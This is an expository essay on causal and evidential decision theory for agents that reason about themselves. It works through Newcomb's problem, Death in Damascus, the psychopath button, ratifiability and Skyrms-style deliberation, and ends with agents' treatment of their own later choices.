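# Causal decision theory when the agent reasons about itself, and conditioning on one's own act as a repair

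## Intervening on an act and conditioning on it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Its two best-known rules are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, the agent picks the act with the best expected effects and ignores anything the act merely indicates. Under EDT, the agent picks the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act, so what the act indicates also counts.

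For most everyday choices the two rules agree. They disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about something it doesn't influence. This happens easily when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. Someone may have predicted its behaviour, other agents may reason as it does, or it may have to take its own future actions into account. The causal calculation can go wrong in such cases, and one proposed repair is to evaluate each act by conditioning on "I take this action".

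### Two ways of supposing an act

An act is one of the options open to the agent at a single moment of choice. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet. The agent's credence in a claim is its subjective probability that the claim is true, and its utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. In the money examples below, utility equals dollars.

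States need more care, because an act can change how likely they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns values to a similar case. Passing is worth 1 to a student who studied and 5 to one who had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. If the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

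The student wrongly treated "I will pass" as a fixed background fact, even though his act helps to cause it. A state is a way the world may be that the present act does not cause, such as how hard the exam is or what somebody predicted yesterday. Anything the act causes is part of the outcome, and u(a, s), the utility of taking act a in state s, includes its value.

With P for the agent's credences, an act has a causal value

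U(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

and a conditional value

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(a, s)

where P(s | a), the credence in s given a, is P(s and a) divided by P(a). Both sums average the same utilities, and only the weights differ. U holds the agent's credences in the states fixed, so every act gets the same weights. V holds fixed what the agent believes about how acts and states go together, so the weights shift from act to act wherever an act is evidence for a state. A CDT agent takes the act with the highest U, an EDT agent the act with the highest V. The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used V for an act's worth as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if he performed it.

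That question has two readings, because we can suppose something in two ways. Schwarz illustrates them with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to everything else we believe, including the fact that Hitler never used such weapons, we will infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened if the German programme had succeeded, we will conclude that he would probably have used them.

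Conditioning is the kind of supposing used in the sabotage example. The agent updates on the news that it takes the act, and the probability of anything correlated with the act may change. Intervening, written do(a), means supposing that the act is set from outside, so that only the probabilities of its effects change. States are by definition not effects of the act, so P(s | do(a)) equals P(s), and the resulting average is U. Causal theorists have formulated their rule in several other ways, some using probabilities of "if I were to" sentences and some using no causal probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions give equivalent recommendations in any case that meets their background assumptions.

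### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which U and V disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor is anything that fixes part of the payoff by forecasting the agent's choice with better than chance accuracy. Here, the predictor has already filled the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left it empty if it forecast two-boxing. The forecast is right 99% of the time whichever choice an agent makes, and the agent knows all of this.

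| | Opaque box full (forecast: one box) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Conditioning on each act gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Then

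U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

and two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

The usual argument for taking one box is that almost everyone who does so gets $1 million, while almost everyone who also takes the $1,000 gets only that. The agent wants only money and can choose which group to join. Schwarz notes on the one-boxer's behalf that if practical rationality means serving one's goals in light of one's beliefs, one-boxing looks like the better way to serve this goal.

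Two-boxers argue that the money is already either in the opaque box or not. Both options include that box, so the agent is only deciding whether to take another $1,000. Schwarz supports this argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the box and has agreed to signal which choice is better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so an agent who trusts her can follow her advice without looking at the signal.

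Two-boxers compare rich one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't become rich by flying business class. When a one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000, the two boxes together contained $1,001,000.

Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem objected that two-boxers can compare the table's rows column by column only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Here they are not, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing. Two-boxers reply that causal independence is enough. Schwarz thinks the whole dispute is about which kind of independence is needed, with each camp accusing the other of something like the student's mistake about the exam. The two camps have argued for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

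U and V can favour different acts even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked out how reliable the predictor must be. With these sums of money, the average of the agent's estimate of that reliability if the agent takes the thousand and its estimate if it does not must exceed 0.5005. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, uses a game-show version with a sure prize of $10,000 and forecasts that are right 51% of the time. V still favours leaving the sure prize behind, by 510,000 to 500,000.

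### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two players who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are the row player's payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets 2 more by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Yet if both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get only 1 each. In the twin version, the players think alike and know it, so each player's choice is strong evidence about the other's.

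Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between people who are enough alike is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. The best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their predicament and watch what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It might also be a fellow prisoner, who is probably a poor replica but perhaps good enough, since the prediction only needs an accuracy above 0.5005.

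Lewis also pointed out that a Newcomb prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. A twin's decision can therefore count as a state even if the twin decides at the same moment as the agent, or an hour later.

### When the agent's own choice is evidence

A self-referential setting is a choice in which the agent's model of the world includes the process that produces its acts, so its credences about states depend on its credences about those acts. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are examples.

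Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and he never has to think about himself because he is not inside the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her choice of act is a fact about that environment. The environment may also contain copies of her if it is big enough.

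In an ordinary gamble, the agent's act is not evidence about the state. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the box or leave it. Its credence that the box is full is 0.5 whether it is sure it will take the box, sure it will not, or unsure. P(s | a) therefore equals P(s), and taking the box has an expected value of $500,000 whichever of the two is used. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) deals only with problems in which the options do not affect the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal and evidential theorists recommend the same acts in such problems.

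In Newcomb's problem the credence in a full box has to come from somewhere, and it comes largely from the agent's view of itself. Call the agent's credence, while still deciding, that it will take a given act its act probability for that act, and let b be its act probability for taking both boxes. Then

P(full) = 0.99(1 − b) + 0.01b = 0.99 − 0.98b

An agent evenly torn between the options should think a full box as likely as not. One that is 90% sure it will take both should put the chance at about 11%. The causal values move accordingly:

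U(one box) = 990,000 − 980,000b

U(two boxes) = 991,000 − 980,000b

Gallow does the same calculation for the game show and uses it to relate the two rules. At b = 0, where the agent is certain it will take one box, the causal value of one-boxing is 990,000, which equals V(one box). At b = 1, the causal value of two-boxing is 11,000, which equals V(two boxes). So an act's conditional value is the causal value it would have for an agent who had just learned that it takes that act. EDT compares one-boxing at b = 0 with two-boxing at b = 1, whereas CDT compares the two acts at the same b.

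The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent still making up its mind has no credence about which act it will take. If he is right, V is undefined, because P(a) is the denominator of P(s | a), and the definition of a self-referential setting fails too. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that a causal theorist can do without act probabilities but that a deliberating agent can still have them. They are hard to measure by the usual method of offering bets, because a bet on one's own act may change the act, just as a thermometer can warm or cool the liquid it measures. This difficulty seems to be no reason to deny that the credences exist.

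### Three assumptions behind the causal calculation

An agent can use U as it stands only if its credences in the states do not change while it deliberates, it can treat its later choices as given, and it can vary its present act without varying anything else. The coin-toss box meets all three conditions without any effort by the agent.

The formula for U uses a single probability P(s) for each state, but in a self-referential setting that probability changes as the agent makes up its mind. In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation stays the same throughout. As b rises from 0 to 1, the causal value of two-boxing falls from $991,000 to $11,000, but it is always $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. In other problems, the ranking of the acts reverses as the agent leans towards one or another.

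The utility u(a, s) has to cover everything that follows from the act, including the agent's own later choices. For example, a gym membership is worth buying only if the buyer will go. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common, the standard of maximising expected utility applies only to options an agent can adopt immediately and at will. Nobody can adopt a whole sequence of choices that way, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. The buyer must therefore forecast her own visits roughly as she would forecast the weather, although they will result from deliberation much like her current deliberation.

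The operation do(a) varies only the present act and leaves everything that is not an effect of it unchanged. Christopher Hitchcock has argued that an agent should pretend its act is free of causal influence. This pretence does no harm in the case of the coin-toss box. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sets its own act to "cooperate" must leave its credence about the twin unchanged, even though the same reasoning produces both acts. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same source code and the same experiences should choose as though it controlled both. They answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". A causal theorist draws it around a single robot, because nothing that robot does can affect the other.

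## Choices whose causal value shifts as the agent leans towards them

In a self-referential setting, the agent's credence in a state depends on what it expects to do. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the acts open to it, the law of total probability gives

P(s) = Σⱼ P(bⱼ) P(s | bⱼ)

where each P(bⱼ) is an act probability. Let U(a | b) be the causal value that act a has for an agent who is sure it will take act b:

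U(a | b) = Σₛ P(s | b) u(a, s)

Putting the expression for P(s) into the formula for U gives

U(a) = Σⱼ P(bⱼ) U(a | bⱼ)

An act's causal value is therefore a weighted average, and the weights are the agent's credences about what it will do. Philosophers call this decision dependence. Once the agent is sure it will do a, P(a) is 1 and every other weight is 0, so the causal value of a is U(a | a), which equals V(a), as in Newcomb's problem.

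The derivation assumes that leaning towards an act changes the act probabilities but leaves each P(s | b) unchanged. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, derives this from Jeffrey conditionalization, Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that makes someone more confident of a claim without making them certain. A traveller who starts walking towards Aleppo becomes more confident of ending up there. Under the rule, he then updates his other credences using the conditional credences he already had.

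It also matters what kind of accuracy a predictor has. Robert Stalnaker, one of the founders of CDT, recalled that his first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that nearly everyone will take both boxes, so a predictor can be about 90% accurate by forecasting two-boxing for everybody. Such a forecast is no evidence about how a person's choice is related to what is in their box, and it produces no decision dependence. Fusco rules it out by requiring the predictor to be accurate conditional on each act.

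Decision dependence does not by itself change which act has the higher causal value. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead however likely the agent thinks she is to one-box. When there are only two acts, each one's causal value changes linearly with the probability of either act, so the ranking can reverse at most once. It reverses if one act is better when the agent is sure of one choice but worse when she is sure of the other.

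### Paying for a tax exemption

With more than two acts, an outdated credence can be costly even in a Newcomb problem. Suppose that the tax office takes half of whatever the agent finds in the boxes, unless the agent pays $900 beforehand to make the money tax-free. The agent must press one of four buttons, which settle both how many boxes it takes and whether it pays the fee. The payoffs after tax are

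| Button | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, no fee | $500,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 |
| One box, fee | $999,100 | −$900 |
| Two boxes, fee | $1,000,100 | $100 |

Suppose also that two thirds of people take one box, and that the agent initially thinks of itself as a typical person. Its credence that the opaque box is full is then about 2/3. The causal value of taking two boxes is about $666,767 with the fee and $333,833 without it. Each one-box button has a lower causal value than its two-box counterpart, so the agent pays the fee and takes both boxes.

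By doing so, it gives itself excellent evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the forecast is right 99.99% of the time, a two-boxer who pays the fee ends up with $200 on average, compared with $550 for one who declines it. In all but one case in 10,000, the agent pays $900 to avoid $500 of tax.

Buying the exemption is a mistake only if the predictor is very accurate. For an agent who takes both boxes, the expected gain from paying the fee is 500,000P(full) − 400, which is positive whenever the probability of a full box is above 0.0008. Against the 99% accurate predictor of the original problem, a two-boxer still has a 1% chance of a million dollars and so should buy the exemption.

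An obvious fix is for the agent to notice that it is about to take both boxes, update its credence in a full box to 0.0001, and recalculate. Taking both boxes without paying the fee then comes out best, and it remains best if the agent updates on that choice and recalculates again.

### Death in Damascus

Recalculating doesn't always settle the choice. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using reliable forecasts of where people would be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he survives only if he is in the city the book doesn't name.

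Let survival be worth 1, let the journey cost 0.1, and let the forecast be right 99% of the time whichever city the man chooses. If q is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be there is

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round, so

U(stay) = 0.01 + 0.98q

U(go) = (0.99 − 0.98q) − 0.1 = 0.89 − 0.98q

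If he is sure he will stay, going is worth 0.89 and staying 0.01. If he is sure he will go, staying is worth 0.99 and going −0.09. Each time he settles on a city and updates, the other city looks much better. If q is his probability of going, the two values are equal when 1.96q = 0.88, so q is about 0.449 and each act has a causal value of 0.45.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) points out that a causal agent in this position cannot be certain of its choice before making it. If it were certain of going to Aleppo, it would either be wrong about itself or be about to take the act with the lower causal value.

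An EDT agent does not have this problem. V(stay) is 0.01 and V(go) is −0.09, so it stays at home, where it will almost certainly die but does not have to pay the fare.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would prefer a world without psychopaths, but it would much rather live with them than die. It is also confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, so pressing looks plainly wrong.

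Let pressing be worth +10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if it is, and let refraining be worth 0. Suppose that P(psychopath | press) is 0.95 and P(psychopath | refrain) is 0.01. With r for the act probability of pressing,

P(psychopath) = 0.01 + 0.94r

U(press) = 10 − 110 × P(psychopath) = 8.9 − 103.4r

while U(refrain) is always 0. Consider an agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of pressing. It puts its chance of being a psychopath at about 3%, so pressing has a causal value of about 6.8. If it acts on this number it presses the button, and of the agents who press it, 95% die. V(press) is −94.5.

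As in Damascus, the two acts have equal value at an intermediate credence. U(press) reaches 0 when r is about 0.086, where the agent gives itself a 1 in 11 chance of being a psychopath. Pressing looks better below that value of r, and refraining looks better above it.

Egan concluded that CDT is false. He took it to require whatever act has the best expected outcome given the agent's initial views about what causes what, and he thought it clear that nobody should press. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replied that anyone whom the ordinary Newcomb cases have not persuaded to give up CDT has no reason to give it up here. Causal theorists have mostly tried instead to show that a causal agent would not act on the 6.8.

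### Deliberating until the values balance

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that Egan has left out a requirement. An agent should evaluate its acts with the credences it has, but it should *act* on the evaluation only if those credences already reflect all the free evidence available to it about what its acts would cause. Joyce compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who has not looked at her face-down card. She calculates from the cards she can see that asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. The calculation may be correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at the card for free.

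The agent at the button has not yet taken into account its own finding that pressing looks better than refraining. If it takes itself to be free, and to be the sort of agent that does what it judges best, this finding should make it more confident that it will press. Since pressing is evidence that it is a psychopath, it should also become more confident that it is one, which lowers the value of pressing. It then has to evaluate its acts again, and repeat this until the evaluation gives it no new evidence.

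Joyce takes his model of this process from Brian Skyrms, who worked it out in 1990. At each stage the agent calculates the causal value of every act and also the value of the status quo, which is the average of those causal values weighted by the current act probabilities. It then raises the probability of acts that beat the status quo and lowers the probability of those that fall short. One such rule is

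new P(a) = P(a) × U(a) / U(status quo)

on a utility scale whose lowest point is zero. For the button this means adding 100 to every utility. An agent that begins with a 0.5 credence in pressing moves to about 0.36, then 0.29, then 0.24, and gradually approaches 0.086. It is important that the changes are gradual. An agent that became certain of the better-looking act at every step would swing back and forth forever.

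Frank Arntzenius has proposed a similar account, and for some problems these accounts are all that CDT needs. In the four-button problem, an agent that starts out open to every button ends up practically certain that it will take two boxes without the fee. In Newcomb's problem, it becomes certain that it will two-box. Joyce thinks the prominence of Newcomb's problem, where every set of credences favours the same act, explains why causal theorists have often written as though only initial credences mattered.

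Joyce applies the method to another of Egan's cases. You are aiming a gun at a despot, and your country will be better off if you kill him (+10) but much worse off if you shoot and miss (−30). Refraining is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. With the initial 20% credence in the lesion, shooting has a causal value of 2. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so leaning towards shooting raises your credence that you have it, which lowers the causal value of shooting. Deliberation stops when that credence reaches 25%, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

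The argument depends on your inclination to shoot being evidence about the lesion. Joyce also considers a version in which a chance device in your brain switches the lesion on at the last moment, 20% of the time, whatever you were inclined to do. Learning that shooting looks good then gives you no evidence about your aim. You should shoot, for the same reason you should accept any bet with a one in five chance of −30 and a four in five chance of +10.

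One could object that a perfectly rational agent would immediately know the values of its acts and have nothing to discover by deliberating. Joyce answers that such an agent would never have had the initial credences. It would start at the balance point, which ordinary agents have to reason their way to.

### What an agent does at a balance point

In Newcomb's problem and the four-button problem, deliberation ends with the agent nearly certain of one act. In the Damascus and button cases, it ends with two acts of equal causal value, and causal decision theorists disagree about what should happen then.

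Joyce's answer is the most permissive. He holds that the acts are equally good given all the evidence, so the agent may take either or toss a coin with any bias. Arntzenius thinks that decision theory settles only what the agent should believe about its choice, not which act to choose. Schwarz thinks the agent at the button should be undecided about pressing and unsure whether it is a psychopath. A problem may have more than one such state of indecision, and he is inclined to accept only the best of them by some measure.

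Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent tosses a mental coin whose bias matches its act probabilities, because they think rational credences should be well calibrated. An agent that often faced this choice, gave itself a 50% chance of staying, and stayed 90% of the time would be ignoring evidence about itself. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both approaches because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

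Whichever city the man in Damascus chooses, he will then think the other was better. Arntzenius counts this foreseeable regret against a choice. Joyce does not, because he holds that a rational agent has to make the best use of the evidence it has when it acts, even if it knows that later evidence will make the act look bad.

The permissive answer is harder to accept for the button, because it allows the agent to press. Joyce doesn't give much weight to the intuition against acts like this. Psychologists have found that people make many errors in judging choices, such as throwing good money after bad, even after careful reflection. In the case of the despot, refraining may look attractive simply because it preserves the status quo. Joyce redescribes the case so that the despot is on his way to murder ten people. Killing him is now worth 0, refraining −10 and missing −40. Every utility is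 10 lower than before, so the acts compare exactly as they did, yet some people feel less comfortable about refraining.

This reply seems stronger for the despot than for the button. A third of those who shoot at the despot hit him, but only one in twenty of those who press the button survives. If an agent at the balance point lets a weighted coin decide, with an 8.6% chance of pressing, it has about an 8% chance of killing itself for very little gain. Soares and Levinstein reject CDT but think this outcome is close to right, since the agent will probably refrain.

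Other defenders of CDT have tried to explain the intuition differently. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon uses the button as a test case for the idea that risk aversion accounts for at least part of the intuition. If so, causal theorists could treat the case as they already do other risky gambles, either by allowing for risk aversion in their theory or by dismissing it as irrational. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT against the button, which it calls the most prominent case of extreme decision instability.

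A different objection applies to any agent that trusts its causal values at the balance point. The man in Damascus thinks he would have a 45% chance of surviving if he stayed and a 55% chance if he went. Suppose that, whichever he chooses, he can also buy a ticket that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if he survives. By his causal calculation, the ticket is worth much more than its price. But Death's forecasts are 99% accurate, so only one such ticket in a hundred will pay.

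Soares and Levinstein give a sharper version of this objection, which they take from Ahmed. Death is now a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000 and the journey is free. The agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin and use it to pick the city. Death can foresee the purchase but not how the coin will land, so a buyer has a 50% chance of surviving, while an agent without the coin is sure to die.

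A causal agent won't pay the dollar for the coin. The causal values of the two cities always add up to $1,000, because Death is in one or the other, so the better city is always worth at least $500. Letting the coin choose is worth the average of the two, $500, minus the $1 price, or $499. Conditioning on the act gives $499 for buying the coin and $0 for choosing either city without it.

Further deliberation would not change the agent's mind, because the coin loses at every set of act probabilities. Updating to a balance point makes the agent's credence about where Death is fit its credence about its own destination. But when the agent compares its acts, it still imagines changing its destination while the appointment book stays the same, which makes the random coin seem useless.

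### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey had proposed another way to use the evidence in a decision. The agent supposes that it has finally decided on an act, updates on that decision, and asks whether the act is still the best one available. If so, the act is ratifiable. In the notation above, a is ratifiable when

U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative b

The agent conditions once, on deciding to take a, and then uses the resulting credences to compare all the acts causally. EDT would instead condition on each act separately, comparing U(a | a) with U(b | b).

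A decision is different from the act decided on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver comes to a flooded stretch of road. Getting through would save time, but deciding to drive through could be a bad idea, since the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. Jeffrey's definition conditions on the decision, while the causal theorists Paul Weirich and William Harper condition on the act itself. In the cases here, deciding on an act is as good evidence about the states as taking it, so both versions give the same results.

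| Choice | Causal values if sure of the first act | Causal values if sure of the second act | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box / two boxes | 990,000 / 991,000 | 10,000 / 11,000 | Two boxes |
| Stay / go to Aleppo | 0.01 / 0.89 | 0.99 / −0.09 | Neither |
| Refrain / press | 0 / 8.9 | 0 / −94.5 | Neither |

Jeffrey, an evidential theorist, hoped that a preference for ratifiable decisions would bring EDT into line with CDT. It does in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, but he later conceded that it does not in every case. Joyce has argued that the reason for caring about ratifiability is causal anyway, since testing an act for ratifiability means asking whether some other act would have been more effective.

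The four-button problem also has exactly one ratifiable act, taking both boxes without paying the fee. An agent that decides to pay the fee and take both boxes will see, after updating on that decision, that it should have kept the $900.

In the Damascus and button cases, no act is ratifiable. Harper, Weirich and Howard Sobel have held that an agent may choose only a ratifiable act, which would mean that the man in Damascus cannot rationally leave or stay. He must do one or the other, so the requirement is not much use as advice. Joyce rejects it. He thinks that when no act is ratifiable, none is forbidden and none is uniquely right.

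Mixed acts, which leave the choice to a chance process such as a coin toss, offer a partial solution. If Death cannot predict how the coin will land, tossing it is ratifiable, because once the man has decided to toss, he has no reason to think that either city would be safer. This fails with a mental coin that Death has already simulated, because a man who finds himself on the road to Aleppo then has good reason to turn round. And as the random-coin case showed, a causal agent will use an unpredictable coin if it is free but will refuse to pay even a dollar for one.

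### When more than one act is ratifiable

Fusco describes the opposite of Death in Damascus. You live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. If she is practically never wrong and r is your credence that you will go, then

U(stay) = 10(1 − r)

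U(go) = 15r

An agent that is sure of either act prefers that act, so staying and going are both ratifiable. The two acts have equal value at r = 0.4, but this point is unstable, because an agent that leans slightly to either side has reason to lean further.

Suppose your credence r that you will go starts at 0.25, perhaps because the predictor has paid you in Hoboken every month for years. Staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. Under Skyrms's rules, r falls to 0 and you collect $10. You would have found $15 if you had got on the bus. To reach that outcome, r would first have to rise while going still looked worse. The value of the status quo would drop from about $6.56 to $6 before climbing to $15, and an agent that only moves towards what currently looks better won't go through that drop.

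Fusco sees no good reason to be bound by the starting point in this way. She would still require an agent to choose a ratifiable act where there is one, but not to reach it by Skyrms's small improvements. You may then stay or go, so CDT in this form does not require you to prefer the larger prize. EDT is less lenient and recommends the bus, because 15 is more than 10.

Gallow and David Barnett have proposed that ratifiability comes in degrees, and that an agent with two options should choose the one with the higher degree. When the options are a and b, the degree to which a is ratifiable is U(a | a) − U(b | a). This rule gives an answer in all the two-act cases so far. Staying in Damascus scores −0.88 and leaving scores −1.08. Refraining from pressing the button scores −8.9 and pressing it scores −94.5. Taking the bus to Secaucus scores 15 and staying in Hoboken scores 10. Two-boxing scores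 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000.

These verdicts are appealing, but the proposal has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer has argued that in some cases it forbids an act that the agent will take, and that has better prospects than every alternative because of what taking it reveals. Gallow has himself argued that a theory that gets rid of instability must also give up the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. This could be awkward for a causal theorist, since dominance is also the simplest argument for two-boxing. The encyclopedia treats how to choose when several acts are ratifiable, or none are, as an open problem.

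### Decision dependence as a defence of CDT

Decision dependence has caused trouble so far, but Fusco uses it to answer an objection that Adam Elga published in 2022, building on earlier work by Ahmed. Elga considers two choices, each between raising your hand and keeping it down. You are highly confident of D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature.

In the first choice, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. It seems you should raise it. The second choice is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the claim that the distant past was such that, if D is true, you raise your hand. You get a million dollars if H is true, and a further thousand if you keep your hand down. You can't influence the distant past, so a causal agent keeps its hand down.

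Elga proves that no single set of credences can support both choices. The proof uses only two facts about D: if D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true, and if D is true and you keep your hand down, H must be false. So supposing you raise your hand, D can be no more probable than H, and supposing you keep it down, H can be no more probable than the falsity of D.

A causal agent will keep its hand down in the second choice, however small the extra prize, only if H is no more probable supposing the hand goes up than supposing it stays down. Together, these conditions imply that D, supposing the hand goes up, is at most as probable as not-D, supposing it stays down. But the first choice requires D to be the more probable of the two.

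Fusco accepts the proof but denies that a causal agent must use the same credences in both choices by the time it acts. The agent may begin with the same credences, but the prizes differ, so it leans towards different acts. In the first choice it becomes confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In the second it becomes confident that it will keep its hand down, and therefore that H is false.

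Her New Jersey case shows how this works with simpler numbers. An agent who follows Skyrms's rules and starts with a credence of 0.25 in taking the bus stays in Hoboken. In a second version, a different predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the agent would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This version is a Newcomb problem, and the same agent takes the bus.

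Elga could reply that you face both choices at once, with the same hand. Fusco answers that this would be a third problem with its own payoffs. If both New Jersey predictors are involved, staying pays $30 if they forecast staying and nothing if they forecast going, while going pays $25 and $20 respectively. The two acts now have equal value at a credence of 0.2 in going, and an agent starting from 0.25 takes the bus. Neither act pays more under both forecasts, so a causal theorist has no prior commitment to either. The same is true of Elga's two bets when the prize for betting correctly on D is larger than the extra thousand.

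Fusco acknowledges that her defence conflicts with the view, held by philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, that what a person wants should make no difference to what they believe. On her account, learning what the prizes are can rationally change an agent's credences about its own acts, and through them its credences about the distant past. Her account also assumes that the agent can become more confident of either act at will, even if D is true and one of the two acts is physically impossible. Fusco doubts that an agent that could not do this would be facing a decision at all.

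## How a causal agent treats its own later choices

As with the gym membership, the value of an act can depend on what the agent does later. Let a be the present act, let c₁, c₂ and so on be the acts that could follow it, and let u(a, cⱼ, s) be the utility of taking a and then cⱼ in state s.

A causal agent can treat its later acts in two ways. It can intervene on its whole policy, the later act as well as the present one. A policy then has the value

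U(a, cⱼ) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, cⱼ, s)

and the agent takes the first step of the best policy. Alternatively, it can intervene on the present act alone and predict what it will do afterwards:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σⱼ P(cⱼ | a, s) u(a, cⱼ, s)

In this formula the later act may be correlated with the state.

Both calculations recommend the same present act if the agent is sure that it will later do what it now thinks best. They can disagree if something may interfere with its later acts, or if it will see the choice differently when the time comes.

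### Planning to behave well

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, intervenes on its whole policy. It learns to predict what it will observe after any series of acts, but it treats the acts as inputs it supplies, so it has no credences about which acts it will take.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the problem with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where the radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room has a utility of 10, misbehaving there has a utility of −50, and the radiation makes the robot misbehave on four visits out of five. An agent that predicted its own acts would value going in at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38, and would stay out.

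A robot that intervenes on its whole policy compares "go in and clean", worth 10, with "stay out", worth 0. It goes in and misbehaves. It learns only that misbehaving in the room leads to a bad outcome, so it goes back in, planning to behave properly. More visits won't help, because the robot needs to learn a fact about its own acts, which its model cannot represent.

Wyeth prefers an agent that predicts its own acts along with its observations and chooses only the next act. Such an agent can learn to avoid the room, but it also needs some trust in itself. If it doubts that it will swim, it may never jump into the water.

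### Paying to bind one's later self

Predicting its own later acts can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem the day after tomorrow, with the usual sums and a 99% accurate predictor. The predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, before filling the opaque box, so today the agent can still affect what goes into it.

If the agent can bind itself to take one box, the predictor will probably notice and put in the million, so binding is worth $990,000. If the agent stays free, it foresees that it will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee this, so staying free is worth $11,000. The agent should therefore pay up to $979,000 now to bind its later self. Once the predictor has filled the box, that later self would pay up to $1,000 to be released.

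An agent that treated its whole policy as under its control would adopt the policy of taking one box and see no reason to pay to bind itself to it. But when the time came to choose, it would reconsider, conclude that taking both boxes was better, and take both. A predictor who forecasts what agents do rather than what they plan would probably have left the opaque box empty.

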